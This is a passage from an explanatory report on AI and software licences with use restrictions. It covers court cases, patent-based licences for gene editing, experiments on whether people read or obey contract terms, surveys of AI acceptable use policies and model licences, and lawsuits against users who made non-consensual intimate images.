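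The current version, Hippocratic License 3.0 of October 2021, has a section for "Supply Chain Impacted Parties", according to Corporate Accountability Lab's *Hippocratic License 3.0 (HL 3.0)*. The Organization for Ethical Source, which publishes the licence, says it gives victims of human rights abuses their own right to sue. Like any named beneficiary, victims could use that right only against an abuser who had accepted the licence. The organisation admits that no court has tested the licence, and Corporate Accountability Lab offers developers free legal advice but not help with litigation.

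Crockford does not seem to have sued anyone for using his software for evil either. An absence of lawsuits is weak evidence about whether people complied, because neither companies that quietly chose different software nor users who ignored the ban would leave a court record.

Trisquel, a free operating system, classes the Hippocratic and JSON licences as nonfree in its policy *Licenses and compatibility*. It does the same with the Anti-996 License, which Chinese programmers wrote to protest against 72-hour working weeks. *The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) examined more than 131 million projects and found no licence in 83% of them. Of the rest, 65% used the MIT licence. The study also notes that developers appear to tolerate the reuse of unlicensed code. If programmers copy code without any permission, a ban in a licence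 probably won't stop many of them.

### The Commons Clause and the Neo4j case

The restriction with the clearest success in court, the Commons Clause, protected a company's revenue. Introduced in 2018, it is a paragraph that developers can add to an open-source licence. It withholds the right to sell the software and defines selling to include paid hosting or support whose value comes substantially from the software. Small database companies wanted to stop large cloud providers from selling the database companies' software as a service.

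According to Open Path's *Relicensing and Rug Pulls*, the database company Redis adopted the clause for some of its modules in 2018. Many open-source developers disliked a ban on competition that carried the word "commons", and the Apache Software Foundation objected on trademark grounds to the use of its licence's name with the clause. Redis later replaced the clause with its own licence, which also restricted competitors.

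Neo4j, which makes a database for storing networks of relationships, added the clause to the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL). John Mark Suhy, whose company had once been a Neo4j partner, helped distribute a version without the clause and advertised it as free and open source. He relied on an AGPL term that lets a recipient remove any "further restriction" that comes with the software. Neo4j sued him and his companies in federal court in California. The judge held that this right covers restrictions added by later distributors, not those imposed by the copyright owner. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order against the advertising, and after a trial the judge awarded Neo4j about $597,000 in 2024. The Free Software Foundation, which wrote the AGPL, supported Suhy's appeal in 2025, and the ruling may still be overturned.

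Neo4j had almost all the advantages that a developer suing over a faked nude picture would lack. It owned the copyright, knew the defendant from earlier business, and could point to lost sales. Even so, it did not win simply by proving a forbidden use. Its main claims concerned misleading advertising, its trademark and the removal of the licence terms.

The claim about removal could also matter for open-weight models. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to strip copyright information from a work, including the terms for its use, if they know or should know that this will help others to infringe. The owner can claim between $2,500 and $25,000 per violation without proving a loss. A person who deliberately re-uploaded a model without its licence might therefore owe these damages, but only if copyright protects the weights.

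### What a patent adds: the gene-editing licences

Patents allow firmer use restrictions than copyright, which mainly restricts copying. A patent gives its owner control over making, using or selling an invention, even against people who developed it independently. In *General Talking Pictures v. Western Electric* (1938), a manufacturer had permission to make patented amplifiers for home use and knowingly sold some for use in cinemas. The US Supreme Court held that both the manufacturer and the buyer, who knew about the limit, had infringed the patents. The objection in *MDY v. Blizzard*, that a ban on cheating at a game has too little to do with copying, does not apply to patents because they cover use itself.

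The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, has used this power over CRISPR, a technique for cutting DNA at a chosen place. In 2016 it licensed its patents to the seed company Monsanto for use in farming. The licence forbade gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, and sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy new seed every year. It also forbade commercial work on tobacco. The Broad's licences generally exclude changes to human embryos that future generations could inherit.

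Christi Guerrini and colleagues described such terms in *The Rise of the Ethical License* (2017) as a way for patent holders to govern a technology where public rules were missing. Shobita Parthasarathy, a scholar of science policy, argued in *Nature* in 2018 that governments should do this themselves through the patent system.

There are good reasons for her preference. The Broad chooses its own bans and can drop them, and a farmer harmed by a forbidden gene drive could not sue for infringement of the Broad's patent. Monsanto had promised in 1999 not to sell sterile seeds, so the licence's ban on them barely constrained it. Patents also last only about twenty years, so the Broad's earliest CRISPR patents will expire around 2033, whether or not gene drives are safer by then. Patent rights are also national. The European Patent Office revoked one of the Broad's patents in 2018, and the University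 of California and its partners hold competing patents that they can license on different terms.

Later in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. No patent holder seems to have sued him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Public law had not prevented the births either, but it gave other scientists a much stronger reason not to copy him.

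Few model developers could use patents in the same way. Much of the technology behind image generators comes from published research, and since *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) American courts have rejected many software patents as claims to abstract ideas. A valid patent on running a particular kind of model would let its owner sue someone who had never seen the licence. It would also let the owner keep out competitors, as a property right in the weights would.

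### How software bans became behavioural-use licences

Contractor and colleagues first circulated their proposal for AI licences in 2020. OpenAI had at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and offered the successor, GPT-3, only as a hosted service. The proposal gave other developers a way to publish a model with conditions, rather than withhold it or publish it without any.

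The sample licence in the 2022 paper adds a list of forbidden uses to the text of the Apache licence. Anyone who passes on the software must include the licence, as under the GNU General Public License. If a user breaks a restriction, the licensor may end the licence, demand that the user destroy their copies, publicise the breach for a year, and disable the software through instructions built into it. None of the older licences described here gave the licensor such strong remedies. Users promise only that they and third parties under their control will avoid the forbidden uses, so they are not responsible for a stranger who downloads their copy.

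The authors treated "Good, not Evil" as a warning about enforceability and looked for more precise wording. They took some of it from the *Montreal Declaration*, a statement of ethical principles for AI. One clause forbids imitating a person's likeness or voice to damage their reputation, which is reasonably clear and would cover many faked nude pictures. Another forbids spreading "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda", terms that users will disagree about nearly as much as "evil".

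Other sample clauses came from technical documentation. The developer of a weather model trained on data from the north-eastern United States could forbid its use elsewhere, and the developer of an image-captioning model could forbid its use to guide blind people. These rules are precise because each model has one use and known weaknesses. They are much harder to write for a foundation model, which has so many uses that its developer has to list kinds of human misconduct instead.

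This difference also limits what we can learn from the older licences. Lerna and vcr did narrow technical jobs that contributed little to any particular abuse, and a banned user could switch to another tool or an earlier version. An image generator may perform most of the steps in faking a picture, and fewer people can build a good one. A ban on its misuse could therefore matter more than a ban on using a testing tool, if the developer can enforce it.

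Contractor and colleagues called adoption perhaps the most significant challenge for behavioural-use licences. They cited research suggesting that permissive licences attract more contributors, and recognised that developers find licences hard to understand and combine. Version 3 of the GNU General Public License does not let people add restrictions when they pass on someone else's program, so developers who build on a program under that licence cannot put a behavioural-use licence on the result. Neo4j avoided this obstacle only because it owned the software. Contractor and colleagues recommended a shared set of standard clauses to prevent a confusing variety of terms, and RAIL-family licences did later become common for published models.

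They also acknowledged that enforcement would be difficult. A volunteer who shares a model online can hardly sue a large corporation, and a licence that nobody enforces may only make its author look responsible. They suggested that developers keep a public list of violations and find lawyers willing to work for free. For uses that are hard to detect, they proposed annual audits or regular reports from licensees. A company negotiating a contract might agree to these terms, but someone who downloads free weights to make a fake picture of a colleague will not comply with them.

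## Experiments on how people respond to contract terms

A contract term can influence a company without a lawsuit, as IBM's request to Crockford suggests. Experiments give some idea of whether terms also influence people who have no lawyers and may never have read them. The main studies observed software shoppers, people signing up for a fictitious social network, and tenants. None involved people using an AI model, so applying the results to model users is an untested inference.

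### How few people open the terms

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 companies that sold software online. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

This is far too few to support the informed-minority argument, which Schwartz and Wilde illustrated with a market in which a third of buyers were informed. In an earlier version of the study, Bakos and colleagues (2009) estimated that a seller would do better to lose every customer who read the licence than to add one generous term on maintenance and support. They also found that shoppers opened the licences of small companies and free programs more often, perhaps because they trusted those sellers less. If so, a famous AI developer should expect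 fewer readers than an obscure one. The study recorded visits to web pages over one month, so it would have missed anyone who read the licence while installing the program or during a later dispute.

In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler used the same kind of browsing data and found that making a licence more prominent had little effect on how many people read it. Those who did read it were equally likely to buy the product whether or not the licence's terms were one-sided.

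People also miss terms that they have to go through to sign up for a service. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 undergraduates to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Almost three-quarters agreed to the privacy policy without opening it. Everyone then had to go through the terms of service, which would have taken about 16 minutes to read. They spent an average of 51 seconds there, and half spent 14 seconds or less. The terms let NameDrop share users' data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Some 93% agreed to the terms, and 98% missed these clauses.

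The two researchers repeated the test with 500 Americans aged 50 and over in *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (2022). This time the terms required users to give up a kidney or other "redundant organ", and 83% accepted. Older people had seemed likely to be more careful, since 65% of Americans over 50 had said in another survey that they read privacy policies. However, the participants believed they were evaluating a site before its launch and knew their accounts could be deleted afterwards, so they had less reason to read the terms than real customers do. Some may also have noticed the kidney clause and taken it as a joke.

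People are more likely to read short texts. The same article describes an experiment in which almost 80% of one group ticked a box without opening the linked policy, while people who saw a 451-word policy on the page itself spent close to a minute on it. OpenAI's ban on intimate images is only a few words long, so many users would probably read it if it appeared beside the box where they type their requests.

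### Whether a known ban changes conduct

Eigen's *An Experimental Test of the Effectiveness of Terms & Conditions* tested whether people would obey a ban when they could earn money by breaking it. In the week before the US presidential election of November 2012, 907 people took an online poll of six quick questions and received an Amazon code worth one or two dollars. As far as they could tell, nothing prevented them from taking it again for another code, and they could have earned over $100 an hour by doing so repeatedly.

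Eigen randomly varied what people saw first. Members of one group ticked a box accepting terms and conditions, and read in a notice that these terms allowed only one attempt. Another group promised not to repeat the poll. Others read that the researchers trusted them, that repeating the poll was fraudulent, or simply that they should not do it. A control group received no instructions.

The message about trust was best at stopping people from taking the poll again, and the terms and conditions were worst. People who had accepted the terms were significantly more likely to retake the poll than people who had made a promise, people who had read the message about trust, or the control group.

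Every group except the control group learned that it could get away with a second attempt. This hint may have tempted people to cheat, so the results don't show that the terms themselves encouraged cheating. The plain request is a better comparison because it came with the same hint. The difference there was only marginally significant, but the formal agreement still did no better than the polite request.

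The term in Eigen's poll resembles a use restriction because it forbade something people wanted to do and thought they could do without being caught. A man who wants to fake a nude picture of a colleague with FLUX.2 Dev at home is in much the same position. But faking the picture is a far more serious wrong than cheating a pollster out of two dollars, so some people who would take the money would never make the picture.

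Eigen's earlier online experiment, *When and Why Individuals Obey Contracts*, is a little more encouraging for developers. People complied more often with a term if they knew about it before agreeing, and with a contract if they had taken even a small part in negotiating it. When Eigen asked them to continue an unpleasant task they had agreed to do, a moral appeal worked better than a legal one. Developers might therefore improve ordinary users' compliance more by asking for a one-line promise not to make intimate images of real people than by adding another page of terms.

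### Void terms that people still obey

A term that nobody reads at signing may still matter later, when something goes wrong and people look up their rights. In one Massachusetts survey, 51% of tenants who reported a problem with their rental had looked at the lease because of it. In *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, Furth-Matzkin (2019) studied what happens when the lease misstates the law. She had earlier found that such leases were common, with at least one unenforceable clause in 73% of a Massachusetts sample.

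She ran three experiments with Massachusetts residents, who each read and signed a lease for an imaginary flat in Boston. They then read that the landlord had ignored a leaking roof for two months and that rain had ruined their television. State law makes the landlord liable for such damage, and a lease cannot change that. One version of the lease stated the landlord's liability, another omitted it, and a third contained a void clause disclaiming it.

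| Response | Lease admits liability | Lease is silent | Lease has void clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay for the damage themselves (397 people) | 2% | 16% | 23% |
| Would contact the landlord (same people) | 71% | 48% | 42% |
| Thought the landlord had to pay (105 people) | 89% | 72% | 32% |
| Searched the web for the answer (same people) | 66% | 91% | 57% |
| Would pay themselves, without legal information (405 people in all) | 3% | 13% | 22% |
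| Would pay themselves, after reading what the law is | 2% | 3% | 5% |

The void clause had its largest effect on beliefs. Furth-Matzkin offered the 105 people in her second experiment a $2 bonus for working out whether the landlord had to pay, and let them use any source. Those who read the void clause were less likely to search than those who read a silent lease. Even among those who searched, 52% got the answer right after reading the void clause, compared with 73% after reading the silent lease.

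The void clause had a smaller effect on what people said they would do. Many tenants would have given up even without it, so the fairest measure of its effect is the difference between the silent lease and the lease with the void clause, which was seven percentage points in the first experiment and nine in the third. Much of the contrast with the first column arises because tenants learned from an accurate lease about a right they might not have known they had.

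Clear legal information almost eliminated the problem. In the third experiment, some people read that the landlord could not use the lease to escape liability. Among those whose lease contained the void clause, only 5% then said they would pay, and 74% thought they would win in court, compared with 25% of those who had not read this.

All these people answered questions about an imaginary television, and the experiment made sure they read the lease. Furth-Matzkin also warns that people absorb a simple message in a survey more easily than legal information in real life.

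Part of the effect seems to come from the contract form itself. In *The Perverse Consequences of Disclosing Standard Terms*, Wilkinson-Ryan (2017) described the same company policies to two groups, telling one that the policy was a standard term in a contract and the other that it appeared on the company's website. People were more likely to think a harsh policy legally enforceable, and morally defensible, when it was in the contract. She found the same result with a second sample from the general population. If people respond the same way to AI developers' usage policies, some users may take a ban less seriously in a separate policy than in the contract itself.

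In *Justifying Bad Deals* (2020), Wilkinson-Ryan calls this habit "term deference" and looks for it outside the laboratory. One of her examples is employees in California who did not leave their jobs for better offers. California voids most non-compete agreements, but Furth-Matzkin cites a study finding that employers there often use them anyway.

This deference harms tenants and employees. Newman and Sawicki make the same complaint about generative AI and suggest penalties for companies that overuse one-sided terms, because a void term can still discourage people from asserting their rights. But a ban on faking intimate images protects people other than the user. If a court held that copyright law displaced such a ban, some users would still obey it, which would benefit their colleagues. Some users would also obey a void ban on training competing models or criticising the developer.

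However, the tenants in these experiments could comply with their contracts by doing nothing. To comply with a licence that forbids nude pictures, a man who wants to make one has to give up something he wants, as people did in Eigen's poll, so the poll is probably the better guide to his behaviour.

### Careful companies, ordinary users and wrongdoers

A ban that may be unenforceable will probably affect careful companies most, because their lawyers read the terms. Furth-Matzkin could tell her tenants flatly that the clause was void, but these lawyers often cannot say which bans a company can ignore, because American courts disagree about preemption and have hardly considered use restrictions on models. A lawyer who is unsure will often advise the company to stay away, as Sonar's lawyer did with the Hippocratic License.

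Ordinary users probably never open the policy. Most don't fake nude pictures of people, but for reasons that have little to do with the terms, and many would guess that the developer forbids it. A ban matters more when it is less obvious whether a use is allowed. A small landlord who asks a chatbot to rank applicants for a flat may not know that the developer restricts such decisions. On a hosted model, the developer could tell him in a message that appears when he types the request. This might work for the same reason that notice before agreement worked in Eigen's experiment.

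A contract term is unlikely to deter a determined wrongdoer, whether or not a court would enforce it. Some of Eigen's participants, ordinary people with no particular grudge, broke an agreement for a dollar or two within minutes of making it. Someone set on humiliating a colleague has a much stronger motive. Filters or the risk of losing his account may stop him, but the wording of the licence probably won't. If he uses a hosted model, a warning that the developer keeps records of requests might have some effect, because he would no longer be confident of escaping notice. We cannot estimate the size of that effect from Eigen's experiment, because it removed the fear of getting caught.

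### Safety researchers and the proposed safe harbour

Independent safety researchers may have to do what the terms forbid. To find out whether a model will help with fraud or produce intimate images, they have to ask it to. They are also more likely than most users to read the terms, and they have jobs and reputations to lose.

Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that developers' terms, and the way developers enforced them, discouraged researchers from evaluating and red teaming AI systems (attacking them on purpose to find weaknesses). They reported that some researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action if they ran tests or published the results. Midjourney had already suspended the account of one co-author, the film artist Reid Southen, after he showed that its image generator could produce close copies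 of frames from well-known films.

This evidence is testimony, much of it from people who wanted the rules changed. We cannot estimate from it how many studies the terms prevented, since researchers who quietly drop a project leave little trace. But the fear is plausible whether or not a court would enforce the terms, because a developer can stop a researcher's work on a hosted model by closing her account.

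The paper proposed two commitments for developers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed accepted rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would protect researchers from losing their accounts over such work. Independent bodies such as universities could decide who qualified, so that developers would not choose their own critics, and anyone whose account was suspended could appeal. More than a hundred researchers signed an open letter supporting the idea.

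Developers gave researchers only partial protection. Several had already promised not to sue people who looked for conventional security flaws, such as a way to steal other users' data. According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI extended its promise to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety after seeing an early draft of their paper, though the exact scope remained unclear. Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide for themselves whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

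A vague promise may do little to reassure the people it is meant for. Furth-Matzkin's tenants changed their minds after reading a plain statement that the landlord could not rely on the clause. A researcher has no such assurance if the developer will judge her good faith afterwards, and a cautious university lawyer may still tell her not to run the test. Someone who claims to be testing the model but only wants to abuse it has no university lawyer to hold them back. This is one reason to let an independent body check who is asking before the work begins.

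## Surveys of model terms and model repositories

The effect of contractual bans also depends on which uses developers prohibit and whether users receive the terms. Researchers can study both without watching anyone use a model, because companies publish their terms of service and the model-sharing site Hugging Face shows a licence label wherever the uploader has supplied one.

### Who pays when something goes wrong

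In *Private Ordering and Generative AI*, Edwards, Szpotakowski and Cifrodelli (2025) report a pilot study of the terms of 13 generative AI services, conducted between January and March 2023, only months after ChatGPT appeared. The services ranged from ChatGPT and Midjourney to those of much smaller companies, and included some from providers in China and South Korea. Nearly all let users own the output, and all held users responsible if it infringed copyright.

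Edwards and colleagues call this a "platformisation paradigm", in which AI companies present themselves as neutral intermediaries, like a social network that carries other people's posts. They object that a model generates content rather than merely hosting it. A man who uploads his colleague's photograph and asks for a nude picture supplies the idea and the photograph, but the model makes the picture. The European Union's new ban, by contrast, binds the provider as well as the user.

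Newman and Sawicki found a similar arrangement two years later in a larger sample. They collected the terms of 86 tools between January and May 2025, starting from a list of the most visited generative AI sites and a list of products that interested a law firm's clients. Of the 86 sets of terms, 75 required the user to indemnify the provider, which means covering its losses if someone makes a claim against it. In 64 of those 75, a breach of the terms could trigger this duty. Only two providers, Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot, promised in some circumstances to indemnify users whose output infringed copyright.

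An indemnity lets a developer pass on costs to a user who breaks a ban on intimate images. If the colleague sued the developer and won, the developer could demand the money from the man because he had broken its terms. The developer would then have a loss of its own to prove. But few individuals could pay a large award, and the indemnity does not help the colleague unless she has a claim against the developer.

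Other terms limit how users can pursue their own complaints. Newman and Sawicki's results table shows that 54.7% of the tools require arbitration and 51.2% require users to waive class actions, though a footnote in their introduction gives 51% and 47%. An earlier study of other online businesses found higher rates for both clauses, at 66% and 65%. About 85% of the AI tools exclude negligence claims. In 83 of the 86, one side can change the terms without the other's consent, and 47 require no meaningful notice of a change.

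A woman who has never used the service has not agreed to any of this. If she does have an account, the company could argue that her claim must go to arbitration too.

### What thirty policies forbid

Newman and Sawicki concentrated on copyright and disputes, while Kevin Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* covers prohibited uses. Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and found 127 distinct restrictions. The table lists how many policies explicitly mention some of the main kinds of content.

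| Forbidden content | Policies out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
| Harassment or abuse | 26 |
| Violations of privacy | 21 |
| Discrimination | 21 |
| Child abuse material and other harm to children | 21 |
| Political content, such as campaigning | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Surveillance | 7 |
| Encouragement of eating disorders | 4 |

All 30 policies also forbid users to generate content that breaks the law, so a developer that doesn't mention child abuse material still bans it wherever it is illegal. Klyman suggests that misinformation may come first because some developers care more about political and reputational risk than about harm or legal liability. A simpler explanation is that much misinformation is lawful, so a developer that wants to forbid it has to name it.

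A general ban on illegal content offers less protection against faked intimate images where those are still lawful. Some developers, including DeepSeek, broadly banned certain kinds of sexual content, while Meta and Mistral mentioned only prostitution and sexual violence. A user who read the policies could choose a model with a narrower ban.

Some restrictions in these lists serve commercial interests. Of the 30 developers, 22 restricted competition in some way. Six explicitly forbade people to train other models on their models' output, and another 16 forbade them to build a competing service. Governments also influence the lists. Baidu and DeepSeek told users not to generate content "subverting state power", a ban that comes directly from Chinese regulatory guidance.

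Anthropic's policy contained 69 of the 127 restrictions, while the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi contained six. Developers that publish their weights listed 24.5 on average, compared with 20 for those that don't. Klyman thinks this is partly because many open developers use RAIL licences, which come with a long ready-made list, and partly because many others have no policy and so don't lower the average. An additional ban may also burden an open developer less, since it usually can't enforce it, so a long list is poor evidence that a developer is strict.

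To measure consistency, Klyman calculated how often two policies agreed on whether to include each of the 127 restrictions. The policies of BigScience, Databricks and the BigCode project agreed on more than 90% of them. The measure makes short policies look similar, because two developers that both omit a restriction count as agreeing. Even by this measure, Anthropic's policy agreed on less than 60% of restrictions with the policy of each of the six other developers whose models Amazon's cloud service offered, so Amazon would have had to enforce several quite different lists. Klyman found little evidence that distributors like Amazon had built the filters they would need.

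Some bans are also wider than developers probably intended. Meta's policy for Llama 2 banned uses related to operating "heavy machinery" without defining the term. Klyman points out that a robotics company might break the policy by using the model to turn transcribed speech into commands for a robot. Legislatures also write vague rules, but they usually hear from the affected industry first. According to Klyman, developers consult neither users nor outside partners.

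### How little developers disclose about enforcement

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on how much they disclose. Fourteen developers prepared reports for the 2024 edition. Klyman notes that ten gave at least some general information about how they enforced their policies. Eight disclosed whether users could appeal enforcement decisions, and seven disclosed whether they gave users reasons for them. Google reported that it had taken no action under its policy on generative AI. It seems unlikely that nobody had broken the policy, so Google may not have been looking for violations, or it may have acted against offenders under its general terms instead.

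Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41. They had rewritten many of the questions and scored some companies for the first time, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. However, some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish.

Two of the new edition's 100 questions cover how a company enforces its acceptable use policy and whether it publishes enforcement statistics, so a company could score well without answering either. The index no longer covers reasons and appeals. Wan and colleagues found companies especially secretive about how people use their models after release and what effects this has. An outsider would need this information to judge whether a ban works. Social media companies, by contrast, regularly publish details of how they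 enforce their rules.

### How many models carry use restrictions

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, measured the adoption of behavioural-use licences, such as RAIL, by counting the licences of model repositories, the online folders in which developers publish a model's files. In January 2024, 41,700 repositories on Hugging Face had RAIL licences. These were 24.0% of all repositories with a licence, up from 1% in September 2022, and only the Apache licence was more common. RAIL licences ranked fourth by number of downloads.

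Image generators were the most common kind of model under these licences, which McDuff and colleagues attribute to the influence of Stable Diffusion, released in 2022 with use restrictions. A modified version has to keep the original's restrictions, so many uploaders may never have deliberately chosen them, and the figures show only how widely the restrictions had spread.

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, looked at the site again when it had 1.7 million models. Almost 650,000 had a licence, and 12.1% of those, roughly 78,000, had licences with use restrictions. The paper describes adoption as increasing. The number of restricted models had grown, but their share had halved.

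The size of the fall depends on which licences are counted. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted the licences on the same site in April 2025 and put 19.0%, still below 24%, in a category for machine-learning licences, which often include conditions on use. More than 60% of the models had no licence label, so many people who download a model from the site see no use restriction listed with it.

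McDuff and colleagues also compared 77 clauses from seven licences in 2024 to see whether the licences forbid the same things, and grouped the clauses into 22 kinds of restriction. Almost all the licences dealt with discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. One restriction forbids altering a real person's appearance or voice without that person's informed consent, which would cover the faked nude picture. They also interviewed four developers who had released projects under such licences. One, an entrepreneur, said that licensing was "not our expertise" and would have needed resources the team lacked.

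An online licence generator puts ten standard clauses in every licence and offers 15 optional ones. Between March 2024 and May 2025, people used it to create 308 licences, and about half of the users customised the clauses. Users were least likely to choose clauses about death or bodily harm.

This is thin evidence of demand, because anyone can create a licence in a few clicks, and the 2025 paper names only some projects that went on to use one. Agreement on the ten standard clauses is also weak evidence of convergence, since users could not remove them. McDuff and colleagues found another sign of convergence in the wording of the well-known licences, most of which shared at least 10% of their two-word sequences with another licence, but that is a small overlap. BigScience, Meta and Google, for example, all forbid harassment, but each in its own words. An ordinary reader would understand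 all three in broadly the same way, but a court would have to interpret each one separately.

### How restrictions get lost

People often adapt a published model and share the result. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared the licence labels of these adapted models with those of the originals. When the labels differed, the change tended to be from a commercial licence to a more open one. Labels for Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, most often changed to the Apache or MIT licence, neither of which bans any use. The study suggests that pressure to be open affects developers more than fear of legal action does. But carelessness would produce the same pattern, since someone who habitually picks "Apache 2.0" from a menu may not know that Gemma's licence has conditions.

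Jewitt and colleagues traced the use of popular models in software on GitHub. They found 136,375 repositories whose code used, rather than merely mentioned, one of these models, and compared each model's licence with the licences in the program's repository. By their rules, 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a program violated the model's licence. In about 85% of these violations, a program under a permissive licence used a model with a machine-learning licence. Only 0.4% of the programs that used models with machine-learning licences kept the models' licence terms.

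The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how one defines a violation. Jewitt and colleagues also checked the same links against the compatibility rules in the European Commission's licensing tool, which were not written with use restrictions in mind, and got 3.2%. Under their own stricter reading, a program that uses a restricted model must include the model's original terms, even if the programmer's code has a different licence.

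That seems right if the repository contains the model's weights. But the researchers found programs by searching for a model's name on Hugging Face, and a program can use that name to download the weights when it runs. The programmer then distributes only code, and the permissive licence covers only that code. The model keeps its own licence on its own page. The share of programmers who breached a licence is therefore probably well below 35.5%.

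The study is better evidence that users don't see the terms. Someone who installs one of these programs may run a restricted model without ever visiting its page or agreeing to anything. Flow-down clauses are supposed to prevent this. Carelessness probably explains much of this failure, since Jewitt and colleagues calculate that programmers could have resolved 86.4% of the conflicts by choosing a different licence for their own work.

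The presence or absence of a licence file doesn't show whether anyone has used the model for a forbidden purpose. Leaving the terms out of a tool for captioning holiday photographs hurts nobody, while someone who keeps every licence file in place can still use a model to fake a nude picture of a colleague.

### Whether leading developers are dropping their bans

Developers can also publish new models without the old restrictions. The table shows the terms that five companies attached to some of their main open-weight releases up to August 2025. Later models in the same families may have different terms.

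| Developer and family | Terms |
|---|---|
| Meta, Llama | Community licence with an acceptable use policy, up to and including Llama 4 |
| Google, Gemma | Google's own licence with a list of prohibited uses |
| DeepSeek | Use restrictions on V2 and V3, but the MIT licence for R1 |
| Alibaba, Qwen | Limits on very large companies and on training other models for Qwen-VL; open-source licences for other Qwen models |
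| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Apache licence |

These releases do not show a general move away from use restrictions. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) records that Meta kept its acceptable use policy through four generations of Llama. OpenAI had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019, so it had no recent restrictions to relax. DeepSeek clearly relaxed its terms between V3 and R1. Stable Diffusion's developers moved from a licence with use restrictions to an open-source one, then back to one with restrictions.

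Competition for users could explain some of these changes. Klyman suggests that developers who want many commercial customers may avoid use restrictions because cautious company lawyers will recommend a model without them. If he is right, the lawyers Contractor and colleagues relied on may respond to a ban by avoiding the restricted version, as Sonar's lawyer did.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. RAIL licences ranked lower by downloads than by number of models. Users may prefer models without restrictions, but the gap could also arise if the most capable models happened to have permissive licences, or if thousands of the restricted models were minor variations on Stable Diffusion. In July 2024 Meta began to let people train other models on the output of Llama 3.1, which Klyman says may have been an attempt to gain market share. But that change relaxed a restriction on competitors,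 and Meta kept its list of prohibited harmful uses.

A proper test would follow downloads before and after a developer changed its licence, or compare similar models with different terms, but none of these studies does either.

Developers also omit use restrictions for reasons that have little to do with market share. McDuff and colleagues think some developers are uncertain about clauses that nobody has standardised or tested in court. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, removed use restrictions from its Dolma dataset, which allowed it to release the OLMo models trained on that data under the Apache licence. The purpose seems to have been to make the licences compatible.

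### Tracking what people do with a model

In their 2025 paper, McDuff and colleagues argue that the most urgent need is for tools that show whether people obey these licences. Existing scanners can detect code under a particular licence in a program, but they are much less able to detect whether someone is using the program to harass people. They were designed for licences that mostly regulate copying and distribution, which often leave public traces. Someone who misuses a model at home to make an image may leave no public trace until the image circulates.

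The paper suggests a public forum for reporting violations, and technical methods such as watermarks, which are hidden signals in a model's output. If the colleague found the faked picture, she might be able to use a watermark to identify the model that had produced it. She or the developer would still have to find out who had used the model, and the man might have tried to remove the watermark first.

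McDuff and colleagues expect that, without such tools, some developers will instead try to make their models perform badly at forbidden tasks. This could stop the man even if his copy had lost its licence, at least until someone retrained the model to undo the change.

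## Enforcement records: suspensions, lawsuits and misuse without consequence

A developer that discovers a breach of its terms can warn the user, close the account, go to court or do nothing. In early 2025, Henderson and Lemley observed that developers had suspended some accounts but that none had sought money or an injunction for a breach of its terms. At least one has done so since, but lawsuits remain very rare, whereas developers have closed millions of accounts.

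### Suing users over intimate images

Microsoft had already sued over misuse of a model, but on other grounds. In December 2024 it filed a case in Virginia against a group that had used stolen customer credentials to access its Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group resold this access with instructions for making intimate images of celebrities, which the terms of use forbid. An early court order let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. The company later named defendants in Iran, Hong Kong, Vietnam and the United Kingdom, and CyberScoop reported that Microsoft was preparing criminal referrals.

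Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) includes claims under the federal anti-hacking statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, trademark and racketeering law, and two torts, but no claim for breach of contract. The defendants had gained access with stolen credentials, so Microsoft would have had trouble showing that they had agreed to its terms. The theft also made the hacking claim much stronger than it would be against a customer who used his own account to make a forbidden picture. Microsoft even sued three users who did not appear to have made anything that broke its content rules.

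The clearest exception to Henderson and Lemley's observation came in July 2026, when Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued Terry Harwood, a user of its Grok chatbot, in a federal court in Texas. According to KEYT, the company alleged that he had breached its terms of service and acceptable use policy by making sexual images of adults and children without their consent. It asked for damages and an order permanently barring him from its platform. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026) describes this as apparently the first suit by an AI company against a user over what its own system had produced. Quartz (2026) repeats Reuters' more cautious description of the suit as among the earliest.

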